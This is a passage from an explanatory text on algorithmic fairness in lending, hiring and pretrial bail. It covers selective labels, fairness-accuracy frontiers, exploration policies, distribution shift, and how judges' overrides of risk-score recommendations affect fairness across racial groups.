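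A decision-maker can even discriminate by deliberately making risk estimates less precise for one group. In an example from Corbett-Davies and colleagues, 20% of both Black and white defendants would reoffend, and a court detains everyone with a risk above 30%. The court uses prior arrests to divide Black defendants into groups with risks of 10%, 20% and 40%. It ignores prior arrests for white defendants and gives them all a risk of 20%. The scores are calibrated and the cutoff is the same for everyone, but the court detains only Black defendants.

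### The frontier when outcomes are missing

Selective labels hide the errors of both the current policy and its possible replacements, so an analyst may not know where the frontier is. In *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, Liu, Molinari and Velez study what an analyst can still learn from the records if past decision-makers may have used any unrecorded information. They measure accuracy by the share of wrong decisions and fairness by the gap in selection rates between groups, which doesn't depend on outcomes.

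One method fills in the missing outcomes in the way that most favours the current policy. The analyst counts each person whose outcome is missing as qualified if the policy would select them and unqualified if it would reject them, so the policy is right about all of these people. If another policy is still more accurate for both groups and at least as fair, it will be better whatever the missing outcomes really are.

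Suppose the current lending policy and an alternative disagree about 25 people in each group. In each group, the records contain outcomes for 20 of them, and the alternative is right about 15 of those 20. The other five have no outcomes because past lenders refused them. Even if the current policy is right about all five, it is right about only 10 of the 25, so the alternative still makes five fewer mistakes. If the same 20 outcomes were recorded but 12 were missing instead of five, the current policy could be right about 17 people and the alternative about 15, so the alternative would no longer be guaranteed to make fewer mistakes.

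Liu, Molinari and Velez prove that whenever the records show that the current policy is not on the frontier, there is one alternative policy that is better for both groups, whatever the missing outcomes are. They also show how to find the alternative with the largest guaranteed improvement, and that policy does not use group membership. This result is useful to a lender that approves most applicants, but an employer that hires one applicant in fifty will seldom have enough outcomes to benefit from it.

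The proof also requires that the current policy make yes-or-no decisions without randomness, and that the records contain good outcomes, bad outcomes and members of both groups for every kind of file. A past rule that refused everyone below a certain score violates the second condition.

The records also determine which combinations of accuracy and fairness could be on the frontier for some possible set of missing outcomes. But different combinations may require different outcomes, so the boundary of the region these combinations form may not be the frontier for any single set.

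The researchers obtain an exact frontier by assuming that outcomes are *missing at random*, another name for having no unrecorded confounder. In their main version, they also assume that selection was unrelated to group among people with the same file, but they can drop this assumption by including group in the propensity. If positivity also holds, inverse probability weighting recovers the frontier for many measures of accuracy and fairness, and the analyst can calculate its margin of error.

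As of October 2026, the researchers had not published applications to real data. They were still developing their software, as well as a statistical test for the version with no assumption about selection. Until the test exists, an analyst can use this version to look for a better policy but can't say how likely it is that an apparent improvement is due to chance.

### Testing for a less discriminatory alternative

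Under US employment law, an employer may have to replace a selection procedure if a *less discriminatory alternative* would serve its legitimate aims. The statistical tests use the null hypothesis that the current policy is on the frontier, and reject it only if the data give strong evidence of a better policy.

*Testing the Fairness-Accuracy Improvability of Algorithms* (2024) provides a test for data in which everyone's outcome is known. The analyst divides the records at random, searches one part for a better policy, and compares that policy with the current one on the other part. Without this division, a search over thousands of policies would almost always find one that looked better by luck. The analyst repeats this with new random divisions and takes the median p-value. To keep the risk of a false alarm at 5%, the analyst concludes that a better policy exists only if the median is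 below 0.025. If five divisions give p-values of 0.01, 0.01, 0.02, 0.04 and 0.30, the median is 0.02, so the analyst concludes that a better policy exists.

This approach also produces a policy the employer could adopt. But if the search finds nothing, the reason may be a poor search method or too few records.

Molinari and Liu (2025), in *Inference for an algorithmic fairness-accuracy frontier*, estimate the whole frontier instead. They test whether the current policy is on it and whether it is best to leave group membership out of an algorithm's training. The 2026 paper with Velez extends the test for a better policy to selective labels, assuming that outcomes are missing at random.

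When a policy is on the frontier, the estimates of its errors and of the nearest part of the frontier rise and fall together because they come from the same records. Their difference then has almost no random variation, so an analyst testing whether the policy is on the frontier can't judge how large a difference would be surprising. Liu, Molinari and Velez solve this problem by giving each record a random weight of ½ or 1½ in one estimate and the opposite weight in the other. The weighting makes the test more likely to miss small improvements.

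All these tests use a strict definition of a better alternative. A policy that closed a 20-point gap in selection rates but made one more mistake per thousand applicants in one group would not count as better, although an employer might gladly adopt it. Failing to reject the hypothesis therefore does not show that the employer has no reasonable alternative.

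## Does a fairness guarantee last once the policy is in use?

A fairness guarantee describes how one policy treats one population, and that population may change after launch, either for outside reasons or because applicants respond to the policy. The policy also determines whose outcomes the organisation sees, so a model trained on those outcomes can repeat an unfair decision without the records showing it. Accepting a few people the policy would normally reject provides the missing information, but someone bears the loss when those decisions turn out badly.

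### A lender's first two years

Suppose a lender replaces its loan officers with a model. Two groups each send 100 applicants a year, 50 with a long credit history and 50 with a short one. In both groups, 90% of those with a long history would repay and 60% of those with a short one. The officers approved some applicants of each kind, so the model starts with correct estimates of these rates. Lending is profitable only if at least 70% of borrowers repay, so the model approves everyone with a long history and nobody else. In each group, it selects 45 of the 75 applicants who would repay. The true positive rate is therefore 60% in both groups, so the model satisfies equal opportunity.

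In the second year, an advertising campaign might attract more young people from group b, so that only 30 of the group's 100 applicants have long histories. The policy would then select 27 of the group's 69 qualified applicants, or 39%. The lender can work this out from the application files because the repayment rate for each kind of applicant is the same as before.

Applicants may also respond to the policy. Suppose 20 people in group b find a quick way to make their short histories look long, without becoming more likely to repay. The policy now selects 57 of the group's 75 qualified people, or 76%, and its borrowers default more often than the model predicted. The loans can change people's files too. *FairSense* (2025) describes a feedback loop in which a loan model gradually lowers the credit scores of a group that started with lower scores. The strength of the loop depends partly on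 how much a default lowers a score and where the lender sets its threshold.

Finally, the policy can keep the lender from noticing that repayment rates have changed. If a new employer opens near where group b lives, 80% of the group's applicants with short histories might now repay. The group then has 85 qualified applicants, and the policy still selects 45 of them, or 53%. The lender would profit from lending to the other 40, but it made no loans to applicants like them in the first year, so the second model has no new evidence about them. The new policy no longer satisfies positivity, as the officers' varied decisions had.

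Kozodoi and colleagues simulated 500 rounds of lending, adding each round's approved loans to the training data. The resulting credit score appeared to produce a default rate of 1.4% when tested on approved applicants, but the rate was about 21% on a representative sample. More data improved the score, but it remained worse than one trained on every applicant's outcomes, with a default rate about 6 percentage points higher on average.

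### Why learning requires some unpromising acceptances

If a model overrates a kind of applicant, the lender makes the loans, sees the defaults and can correct the mistake, but if the model underrates them, the lender makes no loans that could reveal the mistake. Kilbertus, Gomez-Rodriguez and colleagues (2019) call an update "non-exploring" if the new policy accepts nobody whom the old one rejected. In *Fair Decisions Despite Imperfect Predictions*, they proved that a lender that starts with too strict a rule and makes only non-exploring updates can never reach the best policy, however many rounds it runs.

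Some common learning algorithms update in this way once they classify every borrower in the training data correctly, because refused applicants never appear as errors. The proof does not cover a model that extrapolates below the cutoff and happens to readmit people. Such a model could find the best policy, but the lender cannot tell from the data whether the extrapolation is right.

The researchers illustrated the problem with US credit scores for a population that was 80% white and 20% Black. In their example, a new bank that needed 70% of its loans repaid lent only to people above a starting score and trained a model on the results. With a starting score of 650 or more, the resulting policy was practically worthless, no matter how much data the bank collected. Perhaps because it treated almost everyone the same way, the policy still satisfied demographic parity, so an auditor who monitored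 only selection rates would have seen no problem.

Kilbertus and colleagues therefore recommend an *exploring policy*, which gives every kind of applicant some chance of acceptance. Randomness isn't strictly necessary, since a lender could also approve every twentieth application. A policy can accept everyone who seems worthwhile and one in n of the rest, which avoids tossing a coin for everybody, a practice they consider unethical in bail. As n grows, the policy's value approaches that of the best policy, but the estimates become less precise because each exploratory acceptance has to represent n people.

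In the lending example, each loan is 1 unit, and the lender earns 0.3 if it is repaid and loses 0.7 if the borrower defaults. The 100 borrowers with long histories bring in 20 units a year. Approving one in ten of the others adds ten loans that lose 0.1 each on average, so exploration costs 1 unit a year, or 5% of profits. If group b's applicants with short histories have become 80% likely to repay, discovering this is worth 5 units a year. However, the lender would need about 60 exploratory loans to these applicants to be reasonably confident that their repayment rate is above 70%, and at five loans a year this would take 12 years. A lender with 100 times as many applicants would make enough loans within two months, but would still have to wait to see who repaid.

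### Evidence from hiring

In *Hiring as Exploration*, Li, Raymond and Bergman (2025) compared two ways of choosing whom to interview at a Fortune 500 company. A supervised model selects the applicants with the highest estimated chance of being hired after an interview. An exploring model ranks applicants by the upper end of the plausible range for that chance. If two applicants each have an estimated 10% chance, but the chance could plausibly be as high as 12% for one and 18% for the other, the exploring model chooses the second.

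The researchers used 88,666 applications for consulting, financial analysis and data science jobs from January 2016 to April 2019. The company rejected 95% of applicants based on their résumés. The researchers estimated the two models' hiring rates by weighting the outcomes of people the company interviewed.

| Who chooses the interviewees | Black or Hispanic share of interviewees | Interviewees hired |
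|---|---|---|
| Human recruiters | 9.4% | 10% |
| Supervised model | 4.2% | 32% |
| Exploring model | 24.3% | 27% |

The exploring model improved on the recruiters in both figures. It produced five fewer hires per 100 interviews than the supervised model, but yielded more information and a more diverse group of interviewees. It is not designed to meet any of the group fairness criteria. Black and Hispanic candidates made up 13% of applications, so the exploring model selected them at about twice the rate of other applicants. When the researchers withheld race, ethnicity and gender from the models, the shares of Black, Hispanic and female interviewees were still higher than under the recruiters.

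The weighting assumes that recruiters used no unrecorded information that predicts hiring. This is plausible here because they never met the applicants and saw little that isn't in the files. The company also assigned applicants to recruiters at random, and applicants selected by strict recruiters did no better at interview than those selected by lenient ones. If strict recruiters had been using unrecorded information well, their interviewees should have done better.

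The simulation used old records, so neither model could learn from candidates the recruiters had not interviewed. A live exploring model would learn from all its choices, so the simulation may understate its benefits. The outcome measured was whether the company decided to hire the candidate and the candidate accepted, so any prejudice among interviewers remains in the data. The researchers had performance ratings for only a few of the people hired.

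In an earlier version of the study, Li and colleagues also simulated changes in applicants' quality over time and found that models that explored learned about these changes more effectively. This simulation is closest to the lender's problem in its second year, when group b has become more creditworthy and a model that never explores cannot detect the change.

### Who bears the cost of experiments?

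Lenders have gone further than employers by running live experiments. One online lender, described in *Inclusive FinTech Lending via Contrastive Learning and Domain Adaptation* (2023), approved every application for three weeks. It had previously approved 44% of applications, and those borrowers had higher incomes, more education and better housing than the people it refused. Records from the three weeks therefore include poorer applicants who could repay but would have been refused under the old policy.

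A failed loan costs the lender money, but it can also leave the borrower in debt and with a worse credit record. In *Instant Loans Can Lift Subjective Well-Being*, Björkegren, Blumenstock and colleagues (2022) used an experiment in Nigeria to study how loans affect borrowers. A lender randomly split 46,937 new applicants in half. It approved one half regardless of credit score, except where it suspected fraud, and the other half only if they passed its usual threshold. First loans were worth about $3 to $36, at interest rates of 15% to 22% a month.

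About three months later, the researchers surveyed 1,618 of the applicants. Automatic approval had raised well-being by 0.28 standard deviations, mostly by reducing depression, and they could rule out large increases or decreases in income or spending. But 23% of borrowers in the sample defaulted at least once, which barred them from borrowing from that lender again. The survey reached only about 3% of the applicants in the experiment and did not measure effects over several years. At such interest rates, borrowers who repay also help cover the losses on those who do not.

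In an earlier, more cautious experiment in South Africa, a lender encouraged its officers to approve randomly chosen applicants whom it had only narrowly rejected. *Expanding Credit Access* reports benefits for borrowers across a wide range of measures and some evidence that the loans were profitable. Approving applicants just below the cutoff is cheaper than approving everyone, but it provides no evidence about applicants far below it.

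In hiring, an exploratory interview takes up staff time and, when places are limited, takes an interview away from another applicant. An exploratory hire has much greater downsides, including for the person hired, who may have left a secure job and could soon be dismissed.

In bail, a court can learn how the people it would normally detain would behave only by releasing some of them. Detaining someone it would normally release reveals nothing about what that person would have done, so exploration never requires jailing anyone at random. The defendant benefits from the experiment, while the risk falls on possible victims who have no say in it. A court could limit the risk by exploring only among people with minor charges, but it would then learn nothing about people facing more serious ones. Judges already differ in whom they release, and those differences provide some of the same information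 without releasing people at random.

### Measuring long-term fairness when outcomes are missing

An organisation that explores still has to estimate outcomes for most of the people it rejects. Valdrighi and colleagues' work on long-term fairness analyses how errors in those estimates distort a fairness measurement. Equal opportunity always appears to hold among accepted people, so an algorithm that tries to equalize true positive rates among them has nothing to correct.

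They also consider the gap between two groups' qualified shares, which a policy can narrow or widen over time by affecting people's later prospects. The analyst uses the real outcomes of accepted people and predictions for the rest. Let r be a group's rejection rate and e the predicted minus the true qualified share among its rejected members. The errors affect only rejected people, so they change the group's measured share by r·e. Therefore

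measured gap = true gap + r₁·e₁ − r₀·e₀.

Suppose the policy rejects half of group 1 and a fifth of group 0, and the model underestimates the qualified share of rejected people by 10 percentage points in both groups. The measured gap is then off by

0.5·(−0.1) − 0.2·(−0.1) = −0.03.

If group 1's qualified share is really 3 points higher, the groups will appear equal. The prediction error is the same in both groups, but the model has to make predictions for more of group 1.

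The true gap is guaranteed to be at most ω if the measured gap and the distortion r₁·e₁ − r₀·e₀ are both between −ω/2 and ω/2. With ω = 0.05, the example fails the second condition because its distortion is 0.03, which is greater than 0.025. Equal opportunity needs a stricter version of both conditions, because mistaken predictions also change how many people count as qualified.

Nobody knows e exactly, so the method estimates a limit on it from people whom any earlier policy accepted, giving more weight to those who resemble rejected people. The limit is looser when few people were accepted or when they differ greatly from those rejected. The published formula gives only an upper limit on the error, so an analyst would also need a lower limit to rule out underestimates like the one in the example.

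Because the two errors might not cancel, the practical condition is that r₁ times the error limit for group 1, plus r₀ times the error limit for group 0, must be at most ω/2. If errors could be as large as 0.1 in both groups, the two rejection rates could add up to at most 25%. An employer that rejects 95% of each group would have to predict the qualified share of rejected applicants in each group to within about 1.3 percentage points.

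The researchers built these conditions into a reinforcement learning algorithm called SELLF. It penalizes a policy when the measured gap exceeds ω/2. It also penalizes a policy when accepted people become too different from rejected ones, which encourages the policy to keep accepting some people of every kind. While learning the policy, SELLF also trains its prediction model on the accepted people, again with weights.

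They tested it in three simulations that start with real data but use invented rules for how people change. In the lending simulation, credit scores run from 1 to 10. A score rises by one after a repaid loan and falls by one after a default. Each lender starts with 1,000 units of money, and the limit on the gap in true positive rates is 0.05.

| Method | Average gap in true positive rates | Money at the end |
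|---|---|---|
| No fairness requirement | 0.38 | 1,625 |
| Earlier fairness method, outcomes of accepted people only | 0.37 | 1,627 |
| Earlier fairness method, everyone's outcomes | 0.05 | 1,157 |
| SELLF | 0.03 | 1,246 |
| SELLF, refusing the least promising applicants outright | 0.05 | 1,326 |

The earlier method had almost no effect when it had data only on accepted people. SELLF met the fairness limit without needing everyone's outcomes, but its profit was 246, compared with 625 for the unconstrained lender. This 61% drop is easy to overlook if the reward includes the starting money.

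The other two simulations are less encouraging. In the bail simulation, SELLF kept the gap in the accuracy of decisions to 0.05, but no method ended with more than the 1,000 units it started with. One method ended with exactly that amount in every run, the same result a court would get by releasing nobody. In the school admissions simulation, SELLF reduced the gap in qualified shares from 0.15 to 0.12. Even a method that saw all the outcomes did no better, because the gap depended mainly on the students' starting positions.

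SELLF also learned over 500,000 simulated steps. A real lender would have to make many bad loans to learn this way, and the researchers leave a version that learns from existing records to future work. Their analysis assumes that all confounders are recorded, that the way people change stays the same over time, and that earlier policies gave every kind of rejected person some chance of acceptance.

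### When people respond to the policy

*Performative prediction* is the study of predictions that change the population they describe. For example, a lender trains a model and uses it, applicants respond, and the lender retrains on the new data. A model is *stable* if it is the best one for the population it produces, so retraining would not change it. If the lender can see everyone's outcomes and the population responds weakly enough, each round of retraining multiplies the distance to the stable model by a factor η < 1.

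This result does not carry over to selective labels. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) showed that a model retrained on accepted people can end up as far from the stable one as its settings allow, even if nobody changes their behavior in response to it. In the paper's example, every applicant would repay. A single characteristic is −1 for 90% of them and +1 for the rest. The model multiplies it by a weight that cannot be negative and accepts anyone whose resulting score is at least zero. When trained on everybody, the model sets the weight to zero and accepts them all. If the weight starts out positive, the lender sees repayment outcomes only for the 10% it accepts. They all repay, so retraining raises the weight to its maximum and the lender keeps refusing the other 90%, who would also have repaid.

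To fix this, they set limits on each refused applicant's chance of repaying and train for the worst case within those limits. They base the limits on similar people who got loans. Suppose the chance of repaying can change by at most 15 percentage points for each point of difference in the paper's rescaled credit score. If accepted applicants with a certain score repay 60% of the time, a refused applicant one point away has a 45% to 75% chance of repaying.

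If each round of worst-case training leaves the model within κ of where full information would put it, the model eventually stays within about κ/(1−η) of the stable model. With η=0.5, that distance is 2κ. The theorem does not prove that the model converges.

In a lending simulation with 100,000 applicants in each of 400 rounds, the method performed almost as well as retraining with every applicant's outcome. Training only on accepted applicants produced a final model further from the stable model, and a doubly robust method diverged, probably because a hard cutoff violates positivity. The fairness requirement was demographic parity, which can be measured without outcomes, so the simulation does not show that the method would preserve equal opportunity.

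The rate of change, 0.15 here, is also an assumption. Raising or lowering it by up to 50% left the model's average loss the same to three decimal places. But Valdrighi and colleagues acknowledge that a lender with a hard cutoff cannot learn the rate from accepted people alone. In another test, they estimated it from a small set of randomly accepted applicants, so even this method may need some exploration. A stable model can also be far from the best one, since stability means only that retraining would not change it.

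### How much change can a guarantee withstand?

Instead of predicting how a population will change, an analyst can assume a limit on the change and calculate the worst result. Chen, Raab and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness Transferability Subject to Bounded Distribution Shift*, do this for a wide range of group criteria. For two groups, one form of their bound is

new gap ≤ old gap + L_a·B_a + L_b·B_b,

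where B is the largest shift allowed in a group and L is the fastest rate at which that shift can widen the gap.

Suppose a policy selects 80% of qualified and 20% of unqualified people in each group. A group's selection rate then changes by 0.6 points for every one-point change in its qualified share, so L is 0.6. If each group's share can rise or fall by up to 5 points, a policy that starts with equal selection rates could develop a gap of up to 6 points.

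This calculation assumes *label shift*, in which the number of qualified people changes but qualified people's files look the same as before, and so do unqualified people's. The policy's true and false positive rates then stay the same, so equalized odds still holds, though demographic parity may not. Under *covariate shift*, the mix of files changes but people with the same file have the same chance of a good outcome as before. This happened when more people with short histories applied from group b, and the policy no longer satisfied equal opportunity.

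To test their bounds, the researchers trained models to predict income from 2014 US census data for individual states and reused them on 2018 data. The bounds could be useful even when the assumptions held only approximately. Census data include everybody's income, but a lender cannot see whether refused applicants with a given file have become more likely to repay, so it cannot confirm from ordinary records that only the mix of files has changed.

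### What to monitor

The information an organisation needs after launch depends on which guarantee it relies on. It should track each item separately for every group.

| Guarantee | What to monitor |
|---|---|
| Demographic parity | Selection rates |
| Equal opportunity, estimated from past records | The mix of applicants, the chance of acceptance for each kind of applicant, and outcomes of exploratory acceptances |
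| Long-term fairness with missing outcomes | Rejection rates, and prediction errors for exploratory acceptances |
| Worst-case retraining | Whether outcomes of exploratory acceptances stay within the assumed limits, and how applicants change after each update |
| Bounded distribution shift | The size of the shift compared with its limit, and whether the assumed kind of shift still fits the outcomes of exploratory acceptances |

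The organisation has to record which acceptances were exploratory and what probability it used for each. If an employee overrides the policy to approve someone who seems promising, that approval should not count as random.

Outcomes also arrive late. Monedo classed a loan as bad only after three months of missed payments, so a lender using that definition will make several more months of decisions before it can see a new problem. An employer that rates its staff after a year will by then have hired the next year's recruits under the same policy.

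## Do fair recommendations lead to fair decisions when people decide?

Judges, loan officers and recruiters can often override the recommendations they receive. A fairness guarantee for the recommendations therefore holds for the final decisions only if overrides are rare or affect the groups alike. Judges in several US courts frequently override pretrial recommendations. In Kentucky and New York City, they overrode lenient recommendations more often for Black defendants than for white defendants. Overrides can also correct a score's mistakes, and a small share of judges make better decisions than they would by following the score.

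### How overrides undo equal opportunity

Suppose a lender's model recommends loans for 80 of the 100 qualified applicants in each of two groups, so the recommendations satisfy equal opportunity. Loan officers then make the final decisions. They approve 90% of the qualified applicants the model recommends in group a and 70% in group b. They also approve 30% of the qualified applicants it does not recommend in group a and 10% in group b.

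| Qualified applicants | Group a | Group b |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended by the model | 80 | 80 |
| Recommended and approved | 72 | 56 |
| Approved against the recommendation | 6 | 2 |
| True positive rate of the final decisions | 78% | 58% |

If k is the share of recommended people whom the officers approve, and o the share of the others, both among qualified applicants, then for each group

final TPR = k · (TPR of the recommendations) + o · (1 − TPR of the recommendations).

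The lender can't close this gap by recommending more people from group b, because the officers would approve only 70 of the group's 100 qualified applicants even if the model recommended all of them. The lender could equalize the rates by recommending just 47 of group a's qualified applicants, but that would lower group a's rate to 58% without helping anyone in group b.

Overrides can also correct for an unfair score. If the model recommended only 60 of group b's 100 qualified applicants, and officers approved all 60 and half of the other 40, the final approval rate would be 80%.

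A gap can arise even if no official treats the groups differently. Suppose rural judges follow 80% of release recommendations and urban judges follow 40%, regardless of the defendant's group. If three quarters of group a's defendants appear in rural courts and three quarters of group b's appear in urban courts, judges follow 70% of the recommendations for group a and 50% for group b. Judges' responses did differ by region in Kentucky after a 2011 reform. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) quotes an earlier study by the legal scholar Megan Stevenson, which found that before the reform, rural defendants were about 8 percentage points more likely to be detained than urban and suburban defendants. This regional gap then shrank and reversed, partly because rural areas responded more to the reform.

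### How much do recommendations change decisions?

The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) is a pretrial risk score used in dozens of US jurisdictions. It uses a person's age, criminal history and current charge, but not race or sex, to rate the risks that they will miss a court date, commit a new offence or commit a new violent offence. Local rules then turn these ratings into a recommendation.

Dane County, Wisconsin, tested the PSA in a randomized trial from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. Court officials called commissioners saw it in half of first hearings. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* explains that assignment was essentially random because a court employee numbered the cases in order of arrival. *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Danser, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) summarizes the final results. Commissioners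 moved modestly towards the recommendations. For example, among people rated 5 out of 6 for the risk of a new offence, 45% went free without paying bail when commissioners saw the PSA, compared with 58% when they did not. But the PSA had no statistically significant effect on the share of people who committed a new offence (28% with the PSA and 27% without), missed court dates, days in jail or measures of racial fairness.

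Selective labels normally prevent researchers from counting the commissioners' mistakes, because nobody knows how people who had to pay bail would have behaved without it. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) shows that a randomized trial can still reveal the change in mistakes. Suppose each half of a trial has 1,000 defendants, of whom an unknown number N would behave well if released without bail. Without the score, commissioners release 600 of these N people and 150 others. With it, they release 620 of the N and 140 others. The number of people who have to pay bail unnecessarily falls from N−600 to N−620, and the number of mistaken releases falls from 150 to 140. The score therefore prevents 30 mistakes, whatever N is.

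This works only if the score affects defendants' behavior solely through the judge's decision. An auditor can repeat the calculation for each racial group, but the true positive rate without the score, 600/N, still depends on N. The trial can therefore show whether the score prevents mistakes in each group, but not whether the groups' true positive rates are equal.

Ben-Michael and colleagues applied the method to 1,891 first arrests from the trial's interim data. Showing judges the PSA raised their agreement with its recommendations from 70% to 76% of cases. The share of people who had to pay bail was 25% without the PSA and 26% with it, and the PSA had no significant effect on mistakes, either overall or among white or non-white arrestees. The estimates assume that seeing the PSA in one case does not affect a judge's decisions in later ones. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with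 Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) uses simulated judges based on the Dane County data to examine how judges' behavior can bias such estimates.

Even if commissioners in Dane County had always followed the PSA's recommendations, the effect might have been small. Danser and colleagues found that people with higher PSA scores were only modestly more likely to miss court, and estimated that bail would change the behavior of only about 5% of arrestees. They consider these the most likely reasons for the lack of effect, but aren't certain. The null result therefore doesn't show whether the commissioners were right to override the recommendations.

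A sister trial in Utah shows that the direction of overrides can depend on the court. When commissioners in Dane County disagreed with the PSA's recommendation, they were usually more lenient, whereas judges in Utah were much harsher. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) reports on 9,855 first-arrest cases from four counties. In 52.7% of all cases where judges weren't shown the PSA, they required cash bail although the PSA would have recommended release without it. Showing judges the PSA reduced this to 46.1%. Among people the PSA recommended for release, judges required cash bail for about 80% when they didn't see the recommendation and 72% when they did.

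Starting in June 2011, Kentucky recommended that judges not require money bail for defendants below a certain risk score. The economist Albright compared cases above and below this cutoff, before and after the change, to separate the recommendation's effect from the score's. For cases near the cutoff, the recommendation made judges 30% to 40% more likely to set bail terms that required no money.

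Albright's explanation is that a recommendation protects the judge, who can point to it if someone released on the algorithm's advice commits a crime. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) provides some related evidence. It found that judges facing re-election were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote, with little change in misconduct. A court that changes only its score may therefore miss an important influence on decisions.

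### Do judges follow recommendations equally for every group?

New York City's release assessment predicts whether people will return to court. It recommends releasing most of them on recognizance, meaning without bail or supervision. *Alignment with New York City's Pretrial Release Assessment* (Goh, Rempel and Weill, 2025) examines 251,917 arraignments from 2021 to 2023. The table covers violent felony cases. Its last two rows show what judges decided when the assessment recommended release on recognizance.

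| | Black | Hispanic | White |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommended for release on recognizance | 78% | 78% | 77% |
| Judge released on recognizance | 26% | 32% | 43% |
| Judge set bail or ordered detention | 44% | 39% | 29% |

The recommendations nearly satisfy demographic parity, but judges followed them 17 percentage points less often for Black people than for white people. Adjusting for charges, criminal history, housing and other recorded factors reduced the gap to 9 points. Goh and colleagues attribute the disparity to judges giving too much weight to factors the assessment already includes, such as earlier warrants and unstable housing. That could explain only the part of the gap that the adjustment removes. The remaining 9 points could come from racial bias or from relevant facts missing from the data. It is also unclear from the study whether judges considered the assessment at all.

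Many of the overrides look unnecessary. People with the highest possible score attended all their court dates 96% of the time, yet judges released only 39% of them on recognizance when the charge was a violent felony. If the 96% rate also held for people facing that charge, 40 of every 1,000 would miss a date. Judges refused release on recognizance to 610 of every 1,000, so at least 570 of those 610 would have attended every date. However, the attendance rate comes from people who were released, and the others may have been less likely to return.

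Albright found a similar racial pattern in Kentucky, where judges departed from lenient recommendations more often for Black defendants than for white defendants with the same risk score. Differences in the score therefore can't explain the gap, but judges might have known other things about the defendants that differed by race.

In Dane County, by contrast, the commissioners' overrides probably spared many non-white arrestees unnecessary bail. Ben-Michael and colleagues calculated bounds on what would have happened if commissioners had followed every PSA recommendation. More people would have had to pay bail unnecessarily, especially non-white arrestees. These results use only about 40% of the trial's cases. The researchers also gave the PSA's inputs to Llama 3, an open language model, which would have imposed more unnecessary bail than the commissioners did. Llama 3 is an old model, so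 this is weak evidence about current ones.

Laboratory results are mixed too. The review *Man and machine* (2026) describes a 2019 experiment by Green and Chen in which algorithmic advice made people's predictions more accurate, though still less accurate than the algorithm's. The advice reduced false alarms about both Black and white defendants but had a racially unequal effect on high-risk defendants.

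### Useful knowledge, mistakes or different goals?

An official who overrides a score may know something the files omit, such as a defendant's plan for getting to court. The official may also be prejudiced or mistaken. To tell these apart, an analyst must check whether the overrides improve outcomes at the same selection rate. Otherwise, a judge who releases fewer people will seem better at predicting misconduct only because fewer people are free to commit it.

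Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, made this comparison in a large mid-Atlantic city where judges saw a risk score and often overrode it. They estimated what each judge's misconduct rate would have been if the judge had released the same number of people in order of risk score, lowest first. They filled in missing outcomes by extrapolating across judges who received cases almost at random, much as Arnold and colleagues did in New York.

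Overrides raised misconduct by an average of 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. About 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm, and nearly 70% made overrides no better than random ones. The other 10% did better than the algorithm in both accuracy and fairness. *Man and machine* notes that the sample had only 62 judges, so this group contains about six people.

The researchers then tested whether unrecorded information explained the difference. They trained a model to imitate each group's release decisions using only information available to the original algorithm. The skilled judges did better than the model that imitated them, which suggests they used additional information well. The less skilled judges did worse than their imitation, so whatever else they considered made their decisions less accurate. These judges gave too much weight to out-of-state addresses, for instance, and detained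 more low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which another defendant had been arrested for a serious violent offence while on release. In a survey, they attached far more importance to demographic factors such as race, while skilled judges attached more to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources.

Utah offers another way to study overrides because judges there decide from files without a hearing, so a defendant's manner in court can't influence them. Imai and colleagues obtained the materials the judges saw, including police officers' written accounts of the arrests. These accounts contain information that the PSA leaves out, so researchers can include it in their estimates instead of treating it as an unrecorded confounder.

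Some overrides reflect an official's different goal rather than a better prediction or a mistake. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) studied felony sentencing in Virginia. Judges gave longer sentences to people with higher risk scores and shorter ones to people with lower scores, but systematically departed from the recommendations. The researchers detected no gain in public safety or fall in incarceration. An earlier version of the paper reported that judges seemed to use the scores less over time. The abstract of a Harvard lecture by Stevenson (HDSI, 2021) also reports racial disparities in the scores.

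*The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* reports that strict adherence to the recommendations in Virginia would have reduced the chance of incarceration, with a small increase in reoffending and relatively longer sentences for young defendants. A judge may believe that youth makes a person less blameworthy even though it predicts reoffending. If researchers judge such a decision only by reoffending, they will count deliberate leniency as an error. In Imai and colleagues' analysis of bail decisions, the value of showing judges the PSA score depends partly on how much harm unnecessary bail does, and the case for showing it is stronger when that harm is greater.

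Angelova and colleagues cite a 2018 hiring study by Hoffman, Kahn and Li, which found that managers who often overrode recommendations made worse hires. This makes it less likely that those managers' private impressions were generally valuable, but it does not show whether the overrides widened gaps between groups.

An employer or lender could run a trial like Dane County's by showing the score for a random half of applications. An employer should also hide the score from whoever later rates the new hires. Otherwise, a manager might rate someone more generously because the algorithm had recommended them, and the score would appear to improve hiring even if it didn't.

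### Where to put the fairness constraint

Constraining the score is enough to make decisions fair if its recommendations are final or officials rarely override them. If overrides change the decision for at most 2% of qualified people in each group, the overrides can widen the gap in true positive rates by at most 4 percentage points. Dane County's commissioners overrode the PSA in about a quarter of cases even when they saw it, so this kind of limit would be too loose to help much there.

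When officials often override recommendations, the fairness constraint should apply to the final decisions. The organisation can model its officials as the last stage of the process, estimate how often they follow each kind of recommendation in each group, and calculate each group's final selection rates. For equal opportunity, it still has to estimate the missing outcomes, and the officials' private information is an unobserved confounder unless they record it.

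Adjusting the score to offset officials' bias is risky. In the lending example, the model might recommend all of group b's qualified applicants to make up for the officers' reluctance. If the officers then began following 90% of those recommendations, as they do for group a, the final rates would be 90% for group b and 78% for group a. The officers might also notice the adjustment and trust recommendations for group b even less.

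Changing how officials override recommendations is safer. A lender could require a written reason for each override and check whether those reasons predict repayment equally well in both groups. Goh and colleagues suggest training New York's judges and regularly telling them how accurate the assessment is. Angelova and colleagues' results support giving more discretion to people whose overrides improve decisions and less to everyone else. But an employer would need many decisions and outcomes to identify those people, and a manager who hires five people a year will not provide enough.

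## Does the law allow a policy to be adjusted by race or sex?

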